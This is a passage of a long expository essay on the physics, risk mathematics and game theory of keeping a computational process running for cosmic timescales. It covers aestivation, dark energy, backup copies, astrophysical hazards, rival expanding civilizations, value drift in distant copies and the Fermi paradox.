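Even if experience can't be endless, a given stock of energy might support much more of it in a colder universe. The Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing a bit can release, is proportional to temperature. Sandberg and colleagues therefore proposed that advanced civilizations might gather resources early, store them, and do most of their computing when the universe is near its minimum temperature. They called this aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers, and offered it as a reason we see no aliens.

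The potential gain is the ratio of the two temperatures, about 10^30. An agent that converted the Earth's mass to energy at the end of the wait could do more computing than one that burned the entire observable universe today. On this view, waiting increases the total amount of computing far more than expanding does, though Sandberg and colleagues assume that a civilization would expand before it went dormant.

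The full gain is unrealistic because cold objects radiate so weakly. At 10^-30 K, even a computer 50 megaparsecs in radius, the size of a supercluster of galaxies, would need 10^17 years to shed the heat from erasing one bit. Sandberg and colleagues consider about 10^-8 K more practical. Below that temperature, errors come mainly from quantum tunnelling, which further cooling doesn't prevent. The universe will cool to 10^-8 K in about 270 billion years, when a joule will be enough to erase about 300 million times as many bits as now. At that temperature, a supercluster's stars could supply 10^10 watts for 5.7 × 10^44 years, enough to erase 10^93 bits.

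Proton decay would force the computer to work faster and therefore at a higher temperature. If it had to finish within 10^33 years, it would run at about eight millionths of a kelvin. Sandberg and colleagues give a total of 10^80 erasures for this case, but their figures for energy and temperature imply about 10^90.

### Why waiting may gain nothing

Bennett and colleagues replied that the calculation assumes the computer must release its entropy into the background radiation, when it could instead put the entropy into other matter that isn't yet in equilibrium. If an agent has a hot body and a cold one, an ideal engine running between them can power the erasures and put the resulting entropy into the cold body until the two reach the same temperature. The temperature of the background radiation makes no difference, so the agent loses nothing by computing now.

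Waiting helps only after the agent has taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought it all to a single temperature T_R. The only difference left to exploit is then between that matter and the sky. With the sky at temperature T, the number of bits the agent can erase is proportional to

T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T).

If the agent waits until the sky has cooled to a thousandth of the matter's temperature, it can erase about 3,200 times as many bits as it could when the sky was at half the matter's temperature. If it instead uses each small temperature difference as soon as it appears, it gains almost nothing from the cooling.

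Even then, the agent could postpone the wait by building large containers to trap some of the background radiation. Each would be a new cold body for the engine, and the agent could continue for as long as it had matter to build more. Bennett and colleagues concluded that the cooling of the universe is an additional reason to take control of as much matter as possible, even matter that holds no usable energy. The case for expansion is therefore stronger than it is under the aestivation hypothesis alone.

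Their thermodynamics is sound, and Sandberg confirmed that they had summarized his argument fairly. But their analysis describes ideal engines that waste nothing. An agent whose machines radiate waste heat into space would still benefit from a colder sky.

The dispute hardly matters for the longest-lived processes. A megawatt process could run on the Local Group's hydrogen for more than 10^31 times as long as the next 270 billion years, so even if it ran without a break, it would use nearly all its fuel after the universe had cooled.

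### Is dark energy changing?

The minimum temperature and the limits on reach both assume that dark energy has a constant density. Cosmologists describe dark energy with w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. The density stays constant if w is exactly −1 and falls as space expands if w is greater than −1.

In March 2025, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) collaboration published results from more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. Sound waves in the early universe made galaxies slightly more likely to be a particular distance apart. DESI measures how large that distance appears at different times in cosmic history to trace how fast space has expanded.

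DESI's data alone are consistent with constant dark energy. Combined with measurements of the background radiation, they fit a density that is now falling better than a constant one, at a significance of 3.1 standard deviations. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a discrepancy that large about once in 500 trials. Adding supernova observations gives a significance between 2.8 and 4.2, depending on the catalogue. Physicists usually require 5 to claim a discovery.

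That dependence on the catalogue is a reason for caution. George Efstathiou argued in *Evolving dark energy or supernovae systematics?* (2025) that a mismatch of about 4% in brightness between nearby and distant supernovae could account for much of the signal in the catalogue that gave the strongest result. The Dark Energy Survey, which produced the catalogue, argued that most of the difference came from better modelling. But when the survey recalibrated the data in late 2025, the signal's significance fell from 4.2 to 3.2 sigma. The survey's analysis of six years of galaxy observations, published in January 2026, fitted constant dark energy about as well as varying dark energy.

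The best fits also require the density of dark energy to have risen for a time before it began to fall, which the simplest theories don't allow. The evidence for changing dark energy is too strong to ignore, but it doesn't yet justify giving up constant dark energy as the default.

### What weaker dark energy would change

If dark energy did weaken, an agent could reach more galaxies. Suppose its density falls in proportion to a^-n, where a is the scale factor and n = 3(1 + w). Once dark energy dominates, a grows as t^(2/n), and the distance a signal can cover on the map of present-day positions is proportional to

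∫ t^(-2/n) dt.

This total is finite if n is less than 2 and infinite otherwise. One of DESI's combined fits puts w at about −0.75 today, so n is about 0.75. If w stayed there, expansion would keep accelerating and some galaxies would remain out of reach forever. Every galaxy would come within reach only if w settled at −1/3 or higher.

In that case, premise 4 would fail, since waiting would no longer put any galaxy permanently out of reach. Copies of the process could keep spreading to new galaxies, and their total running time might have no limit, but a single process would gain less. Krauss and Starkman argued that one civilization could still bring back only a finite amount of energy, because matter and radiation would thin out faster than its collecting machines could grow.

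The minimum temperature is proportional to the rate of expansion, so if that rate fell towards zero, the minimum temperature would too. Dyson's plan would then face only the other objections, such as failing alarm clocks and finite memory.

Dark energy could instead grow denser forever, with w below −1. The range of any craft would then shrink faster than Ord estimates, and the expansion would eventually tear apart the Local Group and everything in it.

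The universe might also stop expanding and collapse. Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025), in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, fitted recent dark energy data with a model in which the expansion ends in about 11 billion years and the universe collapses about 20 billion years from now. This date is speculative because the data cover only the past, and the universe expands forever in other models that fit the data about as well.

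If a collapse were coming, the value of expanding would depend on the agent's aim. An agent that wants the greatest running time, added up across all copies, would have a new reason to hurry, since each year of delay would shorten every distant copy's run by a year. Distant galaxies would not help an agent that wants the process to last as long as possible, because every copy would end at about the same time. A megawatt process would need only a million tonnes of hydrogen to last until then, and one that used as much power as the Sun emits would need a fifth of a solar mass.

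## How many copies does it take to survive accidents?

A megawatt process could run for nearly 10^43 years on the Local Group's hydrogen, but at a single site an accident would almost certainly end it much sooner. If the site has a constant chance m of being destroyed each century, its chance of surviving t centuries is (1 − m)^t, which falls towards zero as t grows. With m at 1%, the site lasts 10,000 years on average. Its chance of lasting a billion years, written out, begins with a decimal point and more than 43,000 zeros, and extra fuel doesn't improve it. To keep the total risk over a billion years to one in a million, the agent would have to cut the site's risk per century to one in ten trillion.

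### The backup theorem

With several copies, each site can be far less reliable than a single site would need to be for the same safety. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) assumes that accidents strike each copy independently and that the survivors quickly replace any copy that fails. The process then ends only if all n copies fail in the same period. If each copy has probability m of failing in a period, the probability that all n fail is m^n, and the total risk over t periods is at most t × m^n.

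A billion years is 10^7 centuries. If each copy has a 1% chance of failing per century, the risks are as follows.

| Copies | Chance that all fail in a given century | Chance that the process ends within 10^9 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Practically 100% |
| 3 | 10^-6 | 99.995% |
| 4 | 10^-8 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 10^-10 | 0.1% |
| 7 | 10^-14 | 10^-7 |
| 10 | 10^-20 | 10^-13 |

Seven copies bring the total risk under one in a million, and ten bring it under one in 10^12. The number of copies needed isn't very sensitive to the inputs. If each copy had an even chance of failing every century, 44 copies would keep the risk under one in a million. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) suggests that natural catastrophes able to end a settlement are probably more than a million years apart, and at that rate four copies would be enough. At a 1% risk per century, 24 copies would be enough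 even for a run of 10^43 years.

Any fixed number of copies still fails eventually, because m^n stays the same from one period to the next. For a chance of lasting for ever, the number of copies N(t) has to grow. The chance of never failing is the product

P = (1 − m^N(1)) × (1 − m^N(2)) × (1 − m^N(3)) × …

As long as no single period makes failure certain, this product stays above zero if the terms m^N(t) add up to a finite total. Sandberg and Armstrong showed that logarithmic growth is enough. If N(t) = log_a(t), then

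m^N(t) = t^(−b), where b = ln(1/m)/ln a,

and the sum of t^(−b) is finite when b is greater than 1, which means when a is less than 1/m.

With m at 1%, the agent therefore has to add copies somewhat more often than once per hundredfold increase in the process's age. It could start with two copies and add another each time the age in centuries reaches a new power of ten. The risk of failure would then be 0.09% over the first nine centuries, 0.009% over the next ninety, and so on, totaling 0.1% over all time. The process would have nine copies after a billion years and 43 after 10^43 years.

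Survival "for ever" holds only in the mathematics, because a real agent would eventually run out of new places to put copies, and matter may decay. But the theorem shows that surviving independent accidents takes relatively few copies.

### Replacing lost copies

Replacing failed copies takes little work. If a share m of the copies fails in each period, each survivor has to become 1/(1 − m) copies on average to restore the original number. (Sandberg and Armstrong give this factor as 1/m, apparently by mistake.) At a failure rate of 1% per century, seven copies would need about one replacement every 1,400 years.

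The time it takes to replace a lost copy matters more, because the survivors must make up a loss before the rest fail. If copies are nine light years apart and craft travel at a tenth of light speed, news of a loss takes nine years to arrive and a replacement takes another ninety, so a period of one century is about right. At 900 light years, the same steps take about 10,000 years. Each copy then has a 63% chance of failing in each period, and the agent needs 56 copies instead of seven. A lone copy in Andromeda would almost certainly fail before help could arrive, so an agent that spreads widely should scatter groups of neighbouring copies that can repair one another.

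A new site also isn't a backup until it can survive on its own. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) considers a 1% chance of catastrophe over a century and a settlement that needs 30 years to become independent, after which it has a 90% chance of surviving the disruption. The settlement reduces the risk of losing everything by 0.63 percentage points. If it were independent from the start, the reduction would be 0.90 points.

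If copies depend on one another for parts, the agent also has to consider which ones have failed. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, tested repair rules on 22 benchmark networks. Repairing when the network's expected remaining life fell below a threshold saved a median of 4.2% compared with waiting for a fixed number of failures.

### How far apart must copies be?

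The formula m^n holds only if the copies fail independently, and Sandberg and Armstrong call independence "a very hard problem" in practice. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of control systems in nuclear power plants, separates a shared failure into a cause and a coupling factor that exposes several components to it. For natural disasters, the coupling factor is usually that the components are close together, so spacing them apart can remove it.

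An asteroid impact destroys at most the copies on one planet, so a copy on another planet would survive. A star's violent flares or old age could destroy every copy in its planetary system, so the agent also needs copies around other stars.

Supernovae, the explosions of massive stars, reach farther. Most studies consider their effect on the ozone layer, which protects life on the ground from ultraviolet light. *Ozone Depletion from Nearby Supernovae* calculated that a supernova would have to be within about 26 light years to double the harmful ultraviolet reaching Earth's surface. According to *Distances to Recent Near-Earth Supernovae From Geological and Lunar 60Fe* (2023), later work raised the distance for a mass extinction to 33 light years and perhaps 65. *X-Ray Luminous Supernovae* (2022) cites an estimate of 160 light years for some interstellar conditions.

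A supernova comes this close about once in a billion years according to *Galactic Effects on Habitability* (2018), and once in 183 million years according to *Near-Earth supernova activity during the past 35 Myr* (2017), though the two estimates are for slightly different distances. *A census of OB stars within 1 kpc* (Quintana 2025) estimates 2.5 per billion years from a count of massive stars near the Sun. At that rate, a cluster of exposed biospheres a few light years apart would have a 92% chance of suffering at least one such explosion in a billion years, however many biospheres it contained. A single supernova would rarely affect more than one copy if the copies were several hundred light years apart. The agent should also avoid putting them all in one star-forming region, where supernovae are much more frequent.

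Gamma-ray bursts, which come from collapsing or colliding stars, can damage an ozone layer thousands of light years away. *The Effects of Gamma Ray Bursts on Extinction and Survivability* (2026) cites a 60% chance that, within a billion years, a planet at Earth's distance from the galactic centre would receive a burst strong enough to destroy about 91% of its ozone. *Astrobiological Effects of Gamma-Ray Bursts in the Milky Way Galaxy* (2016) implies a lower chance of a dangerous burst, about 35%. The danger appears greater towards the centre of the galaxy, which is a reason to put some spares farther out. But *Is Gamma-ray Burst 221009A Really a Once-in-10,000 Year Event?* (2024) calculates that if bursts with very narrow beams are common, every part of the galaxy would get an extinction-level burst about once in 500 million years.

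A single burst still couldn't hit copies scattered all over the galaxy, because its energy travels in beams. A beam two degrees wide is only about 100 light years across after travelling 3,000 light years.

Shielding can replace much of this distance. Sade and colleagues found that shallow water stops nearly all the gamma rays, and that rock works even better. Machines don't need an ozone layer, so a process buried under rock is more like life on the ocean floor than life on land. In *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events* (2017), Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb argued that an event would have to boil the oceans to kill even tardigrades, tiny animals that survive extreme heat and radiation. That would take a supernova within 0.13 light years, far closer than the nearest star beyond the Sun, or a gamma-ray burst within 45 light years aimed at the planet. They put the chance of such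 a burst at about 3 × 10^-10 per billion years. Solar collectors and radiators would remain exposed, so a buried process would need enough stored energy to run while it rebuilt them.

### Faults that distance doesn't stop

Distance doesn't protect copies from a fault they all share. If they all run the same program and it fails when a date counter overflows, they could all fail on the same day, even in different galaxies. A replacement for a lost copy would have the same faults.

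An article in the computing magazine ACM Queue recommends storing permanent records in separate failure domains (places or systems that the same disaster won't affect) and checking them frequently. The checks matter because a record can become corrupted without disappearing, and an agent that restores a site from a corrupted copy spreads the error.

Different hardware and independently written programs make shared faults less likely. If some copies still share a weakness, having more copies can make up for it, as long as some don't share it. In Sandberg and Armstrong's simplest example, a fraction of the copies always fail together and so count as one. If six of twelve copies fail together, the twelve are as good as seven independent ones. The system that finds and replaces lost copies can also fail, so Sandberg and Armstrong suggest running several such systems, with another layer to repair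 them.

Copies that communicate can also fail together, because an attack or a harmful software update could spread through the same messages that tell survivors where to send replacements. *Space settlement and the time of perils* argues that some settlements might survive a shared danger by cutting off contact, and that a minority of survivors would be enough. But an isolated copy can't ask for repairs, so an agent might keep most copies in contact and isolate a few.

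### The floor under the risk

Suppose that all the copies share a chance ε of failing together in each period. The total risk per period is then roughly

ε + m^n.

Once m^n is much smaller than ε, adding copies barely reduces the risk. Engineers describe shared failures with a beta factor, the proportion of a component's failures that come from a common cause. If the beta factor is 1% and each copy has a 1% risk of failure per century, then ε is one in 10,000, and the process would last about a million years on average, whether it had seven copies or seven billion. Keeping the total risk under one in a million for a billion years would be much harder than making seven copies, because shared causes could account for no more than one in 100 billion of each copy's failures.

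More copies protect against local accidents, but they may raise the overall risk. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) argues that threats to a spacefaring species shrink as it spreads, because the surviving colonies can continue without the others. But *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) points out that each new settlement could also start a disaster that spreads to all of them, such as self-replicating weapons or vacuum decay.

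Ord replied to JordanStone with a simple model. Suppose that each century, each of n settlements has an independent chance m of being destroyed and a chance δ of destroying everything. The total risk per century is then about nδ + m^n, which first falls and then rises as settlements are added. With m at 10% and δ at one in a million, six settlements are safest, while a million settlements would have a 63% chance of destroying everything each century. Ord stressed that he had chosen these numbers arbitrarily.

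The model matters only if a settlement could start a disaster that nobody could stop. In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden thought that advanced civilizations could probably defend themselves against self-replicating machines, and noted that even if the vacuum can decay, triggering the decay may be impossible. An agent could also make δ very small by building spares that can't conduct dangerous experiments or make weapons.

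### Being many or being smart

Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, had already shown that an agent could have a chance of lasting forever by adding one independent copy a year. Even if each copy had only a 50% chance of surviving the year, the agent would have a 29% chance of lasting forever. He also showed that any constant risk of losing every copy at once reduces that chance to zero.

Eubanks contrasted this strategy of being many with being smart, which is the only option for something that can't copy itself. A single system has to keep reducing its own risk. If it cut the risk by 40% each year, the total risk over its infinite future would equal that of two and a half years at the initial level. To keep improving, it would have to predict its surroundings ever more accurately, because one fatal mistake would end it. A varied population can survive many such mistakes, since each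 kills only some of its members.

A single system that can rewrite its own program might also one day remove whatever makes it protect itself. Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Eubanks argued that, for the same reason, no general method can tell whether a self-modifying system will eventually destroy itself. But someone may still be able to prove that a particular design is safe, as Eubanks acknowledged, and an agent could restrict itself to changes that it can check.

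Having many copies also works only if the survival of any one of them counts as success. Eubanks gives the example of an original oil painting, for which the survival of a copy doesn't count.

In practice, an agent needs both strategies. Copies protect it against independent accidents, but only better knowledge can reduce ε, by revealing design faults and dangers that threaten every copy.

### How much spreading does insurance justify?

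Ten groups of seven copies would be ample protection against local accidents for a process meant to last a billion years. Each group's copies could sit at neighbouring stars and repair one another, and the groups could be thousands of light years apart. This would take only 70 of the Milky Way's stars. Harry argues that a migrating civilization should instead move as a whole, because astronomical dangers are predictable, while scattered settlements might come into conflict.

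Copies in other galaxies add protection mainly against a disaster that could spread through the entire Local Group. They would help little against one that spreads at light speed during the first billion years, because it could soon overtake any copies that had left. They would help much more in the era of isolation, when a disaster in one group of galaxies could no longer reach the others.

Isolated groups also couldn't replace one another's losses. Suppose the copies in each group of galaxies last L years on average before a disaster destroys them all, with the same risk each year. If n isolated groups start together, the last survivor will last, on average,

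L × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

Twenty groups would keep the process going for 3.6 times L, and a billion groups for 21 times L. Claiming fifty million times as many groups would make the process last only about six times as long.

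## Do rivals and unfaithful copies change the calculation?

Copies at seventy stars may protect well enough against accidents, but an agent might also claim galaxies to keep others from having them. Armstrong and Sandberg made this case alongside their launch plan. They doubted that everyone able to expand would choose not to. Space enthusiasts, some religious groups, and utilitarians who want to spread value across the universe might all try to settle it. As energy became more plentiful, each group would come closer to being able to launch by itself.

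Criminals or oppressed minorities might leave to escape a dominant power. Armstrong and Sandberg suggested that such a group could head for the edge of the affectable universe so fast that by the time anyone worked out its direction, nobody could catch it. The dominant power could prevent this by first sending "police probes" to most of the reachable galaxies, where they would leave the resources unused and stop anyone else from taking them.

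Whether fugitives could escape depends on whose craft are faster. If both sides have the same top speed, any head start lasts for ever. But a craft at 99% of light speed covers only 99% of light's range of 16.5 billion light years, so a pursuer at almost light speed could set out up to 165 million years later and still overtake it. To keep a lead of 1,000 years, the fugitives would have to travel within one part in 16 million of light speed, which takes nearly 3,000 times their craft's rest energy. Sandberg concluded that when two groups of the same species race for the universe and can see each other's actions, the group with more resources shuts the other out completely. A power with much better craft could therefore wait to launch until someone else left, as long as it noticed the departure.

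### Why two peaceful civilizations might both expand

Armstrong and Sandberg extended the argument to civilizations that have never met. Each would be content to leave the universe unclaimed, but fears that another will take galaxies and use them against it. Since each expects the other to have the same fear, each decides to go first. Armstrong and Sandberg gave no payoffs, but the following illustrative numbers produce this result. Each number is one civilization's payoff, with higher numbers being better, and the other civilization's payoffs are symmetric.

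| | The other refrains | The other claims |
|---|---|---|
| It refrains | 100 | 0 |
| It claims | 99 | 50 |

Both civilizations like an unclaimed universe best. If each were sure that the other would refrain, neither would have a reason to claim anything. But if one thinks there is a probability q that the other will claim, then claiming is better for it when

q > c/(c + L),

where c is what it loses by claiming needlessly (here 1) and L is what it gains by claiming when the other does too (here 50). The threshold is about 2%. Suppose each thinks there is a 3% chance that the other simply wants galaxies. Both will then claim, even if both are peaceful, and each will end up with 50 instead of 100.

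The result depends on how little claiming takes off a civilization's payoff. If it took off 40 points instead of 1, both numbers in the bottom row would fall by 39 and the threshold would rise to 78%. The result also depends on how badly being shut out harms a civilization. If a civilization that refrained still got 60 when the other claimed, because the other left its home alone, refraining would be the better choice whatever the other did. An agent with enough fuel at home may well be in this position.

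If a civilization would rather own the universe than leave it empty, the payoff for claiming it alone rises, say from 99 to 110. Claiming is then the better choice whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would do better if both refrained than if both claimed. If being shut out is also worth 60, each wants to claim only when the other doesn't, and one of them may back down.

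Civilizations could escape the trap if they could check on each other, but distance makes that difficult. Ignoring the expansion of space, a craft that crosses a billion light years at 99% of light speed arrives only ten million years after the light from its launch. When that light arrives, the craft has already passed most of the galaxies on the way. Ten million years is plenty of time to fortify a home system, so an agent that only wants to protect its process doesn't have to claim those galaxies in advance. But it might miss the warning. Armstrong and Sandberg think that a civilization could take over galaxies discreetly with only slightly more effort than it would take to do so openly.

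### Would the fastest colonists use everything up?

If many groups expand, competition could change what they want. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled colonists spreading from star to star. Each colony grows for a while, then sends out craft to found more. He assumed that nobody can enforce ownership of an unclaimed system, so it goes to whoever arrives first. He also assumed that colonies decide for themselves, that their values vary, and that the process lasts many generations.

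Let x be the distance between one generation of colonies and the next, T the time between them, and G the average number of new colonies that each colony succeeds in founding. The colonists at the front are the ones whose choices give the highest

x/T, subject to G ≥ 1.

To see why, suppose that colonies at the front each founded two more on average. A colony could launch earlier or aim farther, accept more losses, and still leave a successor. Its descendants would pull ahead. This would continue until the leading colonies could risk no more losses, because on average only one craft from each survived to found another.

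Colonists at the front therefore put everything into speed and survival in flight. Those who fall behind but keep the same values hurry to catch up instead of building something that lasts. Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. The colonists would use up whatever supports rapid growth, but could leave most starlight and stellar matter untouched because these take too long to exploit.

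This is less harmful to a long-running process than it sounds, because the process's main fuel is hydrogen, much of which is in stars that such colonists might leave behind. Hanson noted that slower waves of colonists could live on the leftovers, though a wave moving at less than 79% of the leaders' speed would reach less than half the volume. An agent that joined the race would face a worse problem, because its colonies would be under pressure to abandon the process to move faster.

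Policing the frontier of colonization would be hard. In a 1998 mailing-list post, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson argued that the resources needed to catch colonists who get ahead grow roughly exponentially with their lead, because those colonists already travel at the highest speed colonies can sustain.

Armstrong and Sandberg replied that Hanson's result depends on short hops and many generations. In the extreme case of their own plan, which uses direct launches, at most two steps separate the founders from any colony, so selection has very little time to work and the founders can keep a common aim.

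The reply is persuasive for a civilization with enough energy for direct launches, but it conflicts with ways of reducing the launch energy or extending the range. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that aiming at clusters and spreading out from there could cut the energy needed by a factor of 100 or 1,000, but this adds generations. Stopping every billion years to regain speed would mean about thirty stops before the craft had reached half of their destinations. If each stop carried a 1% chance of permanently changing a colony's aim, 98% of colonies would keep the original aim after two stops, but only 74% after thirty. Direct launches also do nothing about other civilizations that spread in the way Hanson describes.

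### How close might rivals be?

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) estimated how far apart "grabby" civilizations are. They defined a grabby civilization as one that expands at a fixed speed, visibly changes the regions it holds, prevents others like it from arising there, and lasts until another displaces it.

One of the model's three parameters describes how the chance of a grabby civilization appearing rises with time. Hanson and colleagues used the hard-steps model, in which life has to pass through n very unlikely stages, such as the origin of complex cells, before it can produce a civilization. The chance of passing all n within a time t is proportional to t^n. Their middle estimate of n was 6, so doubling the time available makes success 64 times as likely.

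This makes it puzzling that humans appeared so early. Most stars will outlive the Sun, some lasting about 2,000 times as long, so their planets would have far more time to pass the hard steps. Hanson and colleagues calculated that over 99% of advanced life should appear after today unless n is below 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. They explain our early arrival by arguing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, so anyone who finds it empty must have arisen early.

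Hanson and colleagues estimated how often grabby civilizations appear by assuming that the present is a typical date for one to begin. They concluded that these civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light, because nobody has seen one. A slowly expanding civilization would usually appear in the sky as a region much larger than the full Moon. Light from one expanding at close to light speed arrives only shortly before the civilization does, so few observers live at a time when they could see it.

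On these estimates, grabby civilizations already hold 40–50% of the universe's volume. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and humanity's descendants could meet one of them between 200 million and two billion years from now.

At the galaxy density Hanson and colleagues assumed, such territories would be spheres 230 million to 1.5 billion light years in radius, so neighbouring civilizations would start roughly 460 million to three billion light years apart. One agent would hold at most about a thousandth of the affectable universe. Even the smallest territory would contain the Virgo cluster and all the stars that Hooper proposed moving to the Local Group. Rivals would therefore reduce the total running time of an agent's copies much more than they would shorten the life of the process at home.

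Rivals also make waiting more expensive. Suppose the agent and its neighbours expand at the same speed and would meet after a time T if the agent started now. If it waits for a time d, its neighbours keep advancing and its final radius shrinks by a fraction d/2T. Its volume shrinks by about

3d/2T.

If T is a billion years, an agent that waited ten million years would lose about 1.5% of the territory, compared with 0.2% from cosmic expansion alone. It should then accept a delay of up to about seven million years, rather than 50 million, to raise its chance of success by one percentage point. If T is 200 million years, the limit is just over a million years. These figures overstate the loss because they ignore the expansion of space and treat rivals as equally close in every direction. Even with the loss overstated, an agent that prepared for a thousand years would lose less than one part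 in 100,000 of the territory.

### How reliable are these estimates?

The estimates depend on several contested assumptions. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) uses the history of Earth's environment to challenge the idea that human evolution required a series of extremely unlikely steps. It proposes an alternative that makes beings like humans more probable, but doesn't claim to have disproved the original. If the alternative is right, the argument based on how early humans appeared is weaker, but rivals are not necessarily rarer.

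Another weak point is the assumption that expansion would be visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the empty sky may rule out conspicuous empires but not quiet expansion by machines. Hanson and colleagues had allowed for this. If claimed regions look only slightly different from unclaimed ones, astronomers can't use the empty sky to estimate the speed of expansion, and they might one day find faint circular borders in the sky.

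In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) assumed only that each galaxy has a constant chance per year of starting a wave that spreads at a fixed speed and leaves no room for observers like us. This avoids the hard-steps model. For waves that could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and move at a tenth of light speed, half the universe would be full by now if one galaxy in a million had ever started one. At nearly light speed, one in a billion would be enough. The filled fraction is 1 − exp(−kλ), where λ is the rate at which waves start and k depends on their speed and starting date. Raising it from half to 99.9% therefore takes only ten times as many launches.

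Kipping's model shows how few expanders it would take to fill the universe, but not how many exist, so an agent deciding whether to pre-empt others still has no good estimate of q.

### Copies that become rivals

Expansion can also create the rivals an agent fears, because a copy might slowly change its aims, a process known as value drift. Suppose the agent wants to keep a simulated society running. After a billion years, a distant copy might decide that a compressed record of the society is good enough, or that the energy would be better used on a society of its own.

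Each extra copy helps protect the process against accidents, but it could also turn against the other copies. If an agent sent one copy to each of the 4.13 billion galaxies in Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest plan, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of becoming hostile, there would be a 98% chance of at least one hostile copy. Keeping that chance below 1% would require each copy to have less than a one-in-400-billion chance of becoming hostile.

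Most changes of aim would do little damage. If a copy lost interest in the process, the agent would lose one site, which other copies might replace. Copies that came to value expansion for its own sake would be dangerous because they would multiply. Even if such copies rarely arose, the selection Hanson described would favour them.

Distance makes it hard to correct a copy that has changed. If the copy is a billion light years away, the agent learns of the change more than a billion years late, and its reply takes even longer to arrive. Copies that settle more than halfway to the farthest point light can reach can never report home. The agent could post guards near each copy, but the guards might change too.

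The philosopher Phil Torres has argued that colonies with no common authority would live in fear of one another, much as Thomas Hobbes thought people would without a government. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls this picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive". The game above suggests the danger depends on what the colonies could gain by attacking. A colony with plenty of fuel and strong defences has little reason to strike first, but one that thinks a single fast attack would destroy it may do so.

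Copies in other groups of galaxies stop being a danger once the era of isolation begins, but after that the agent can no longer correct them.

Pre-emption requires a fleet of police probes that stays loyal in millions or billions of galaxies and has enough power to stop any newcomer. If a rebellious probe would do as much harm as an outside rival, claiming the universe makes sense only if it prevents more rivals than it creates. The cost c in the game then includes the risk of rebellion as well as the energy for the launch.

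### Can an agent fix the aims of its copies?

*AGI and lock-in* argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work people can, would make it possible to preserve detailed goals almost perfectly. Institutions run by such systems could pursue those goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

Storing the goal is the simplest part of this. A site can compare spare copies of the file that describes the goal. It can also attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the file that almost always changes when the file does. A 256-bit checksum would miss a random change only about once in 10^77 cases. A site can run all these checks itself, so they work even after it loses contact with home.

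Even if a file never changes, its readers may come to interpret it differently. A goal such as "keep this society running" doesn't specify whether the society may change its laws, merge with another, or pause for a million years. An agent could store a complete copy of its own mind and consult it whenever a question came up. But the copy would have to understand a situation that had been changing for a billion years, and teaching it about those changes might alter its judgement.

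Some designs may be more prone to drift than others. If a system keeps its goal separate from what it learns, new knowledge may leave the goal intact. Human values seem to depend on many habits and intuitions that experience can alter, and a system built that way would be much harder to keep stable.

Making the goal permanent has a drawback even if it works. A mistake in the original goal would spread to every copy, and a system that blocked all changes would also block the correction. Some changes are also necessary, because copies must learn enough to repair themselves and respond to rivals. The agent could send simpler machines that only collect energy or store spares. These would be less able to turn against it, but they would also be bad at policing others.

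### Is the empty sky evidence that expansion doesn't pay?

The Fermi paradox is the apparent absence of aliens despite the many places where they could have arisen. If expansion were worthwhile, another civilization should perhaps have reached us already. One possible explanation is that civilizations that try to expand do badly.

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) proposed such an explanation in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*. They argued that a civilization can't sustain exponential growth, because its consumption eventually exceeds its resources. Fast-growing civilizations would collapse, and those that last would have to grow slowly, perhaps too slowly to have reached Earth. They based this on human history, in which some societies exhausted their resources while others, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari, lived without rapid growth. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) takes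 this to imply that surviving civilizations would keep their economies steady or let them shrink, and would be too busy looking after their planets to do anything conspicuous.

Exponential growth has to end, but a civilization can spread without it. A society with steady energy use could save for a single launch, and its probes could stop copying themselves once they had reached their targets. Even a slowly growing civilization could cross the galaxy. A frontier that took ten billion years to cover the Milky Way's 100,000 light years would advance at an average of only three kilometres per second, about a fifth of the speed of the Voyager 1 probe. To remain local for that long, a civilization would have to stop expanding or pause most of the time.

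The explanation also has to apply to nearly everyone. Kipping repeats an older objection, that it is a mistake (the "monocultural fallacy") to assume that all civilizations, or all the groups within one, would behave alike. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that craft travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. Suppose one in a thousand of those galaxies had a civilization able to launch. Each civilization's chance of launching would have to be below 1 in 3,700 for there to be even a 50% chance that none did.

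A single early civilization could avoid this problem by enforcing restraint on all the others. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that its probes might already be here, following instructions that one decision-maker set long ago. That would explain the quiet without requiring every civilization to agree, but it would also mean that one civilization had expanded successfully, so the quiet would not be evidence against expansion.

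The simplest alternative explanation for the empty sky is that almost no civilizations have existed within range, in which case it is no evidence about whether expansion works. It would also be weak evidence if every civilization had chosen not to expand, since their reasons might have been moral. An agent trying to prolong one process would learn more from a civilization that had tried to expand and failed, but astronomers haven't found one.

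It is also possible that expanders already fill most of the universe and we live in one of the remaining gaps. Observers like us could arise only where no expander had yet arrived, so finding our neighbourhood empty is weak evidence about the rest of the universe. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) notes that astronomers could test this possibility by searching distant galaxies.

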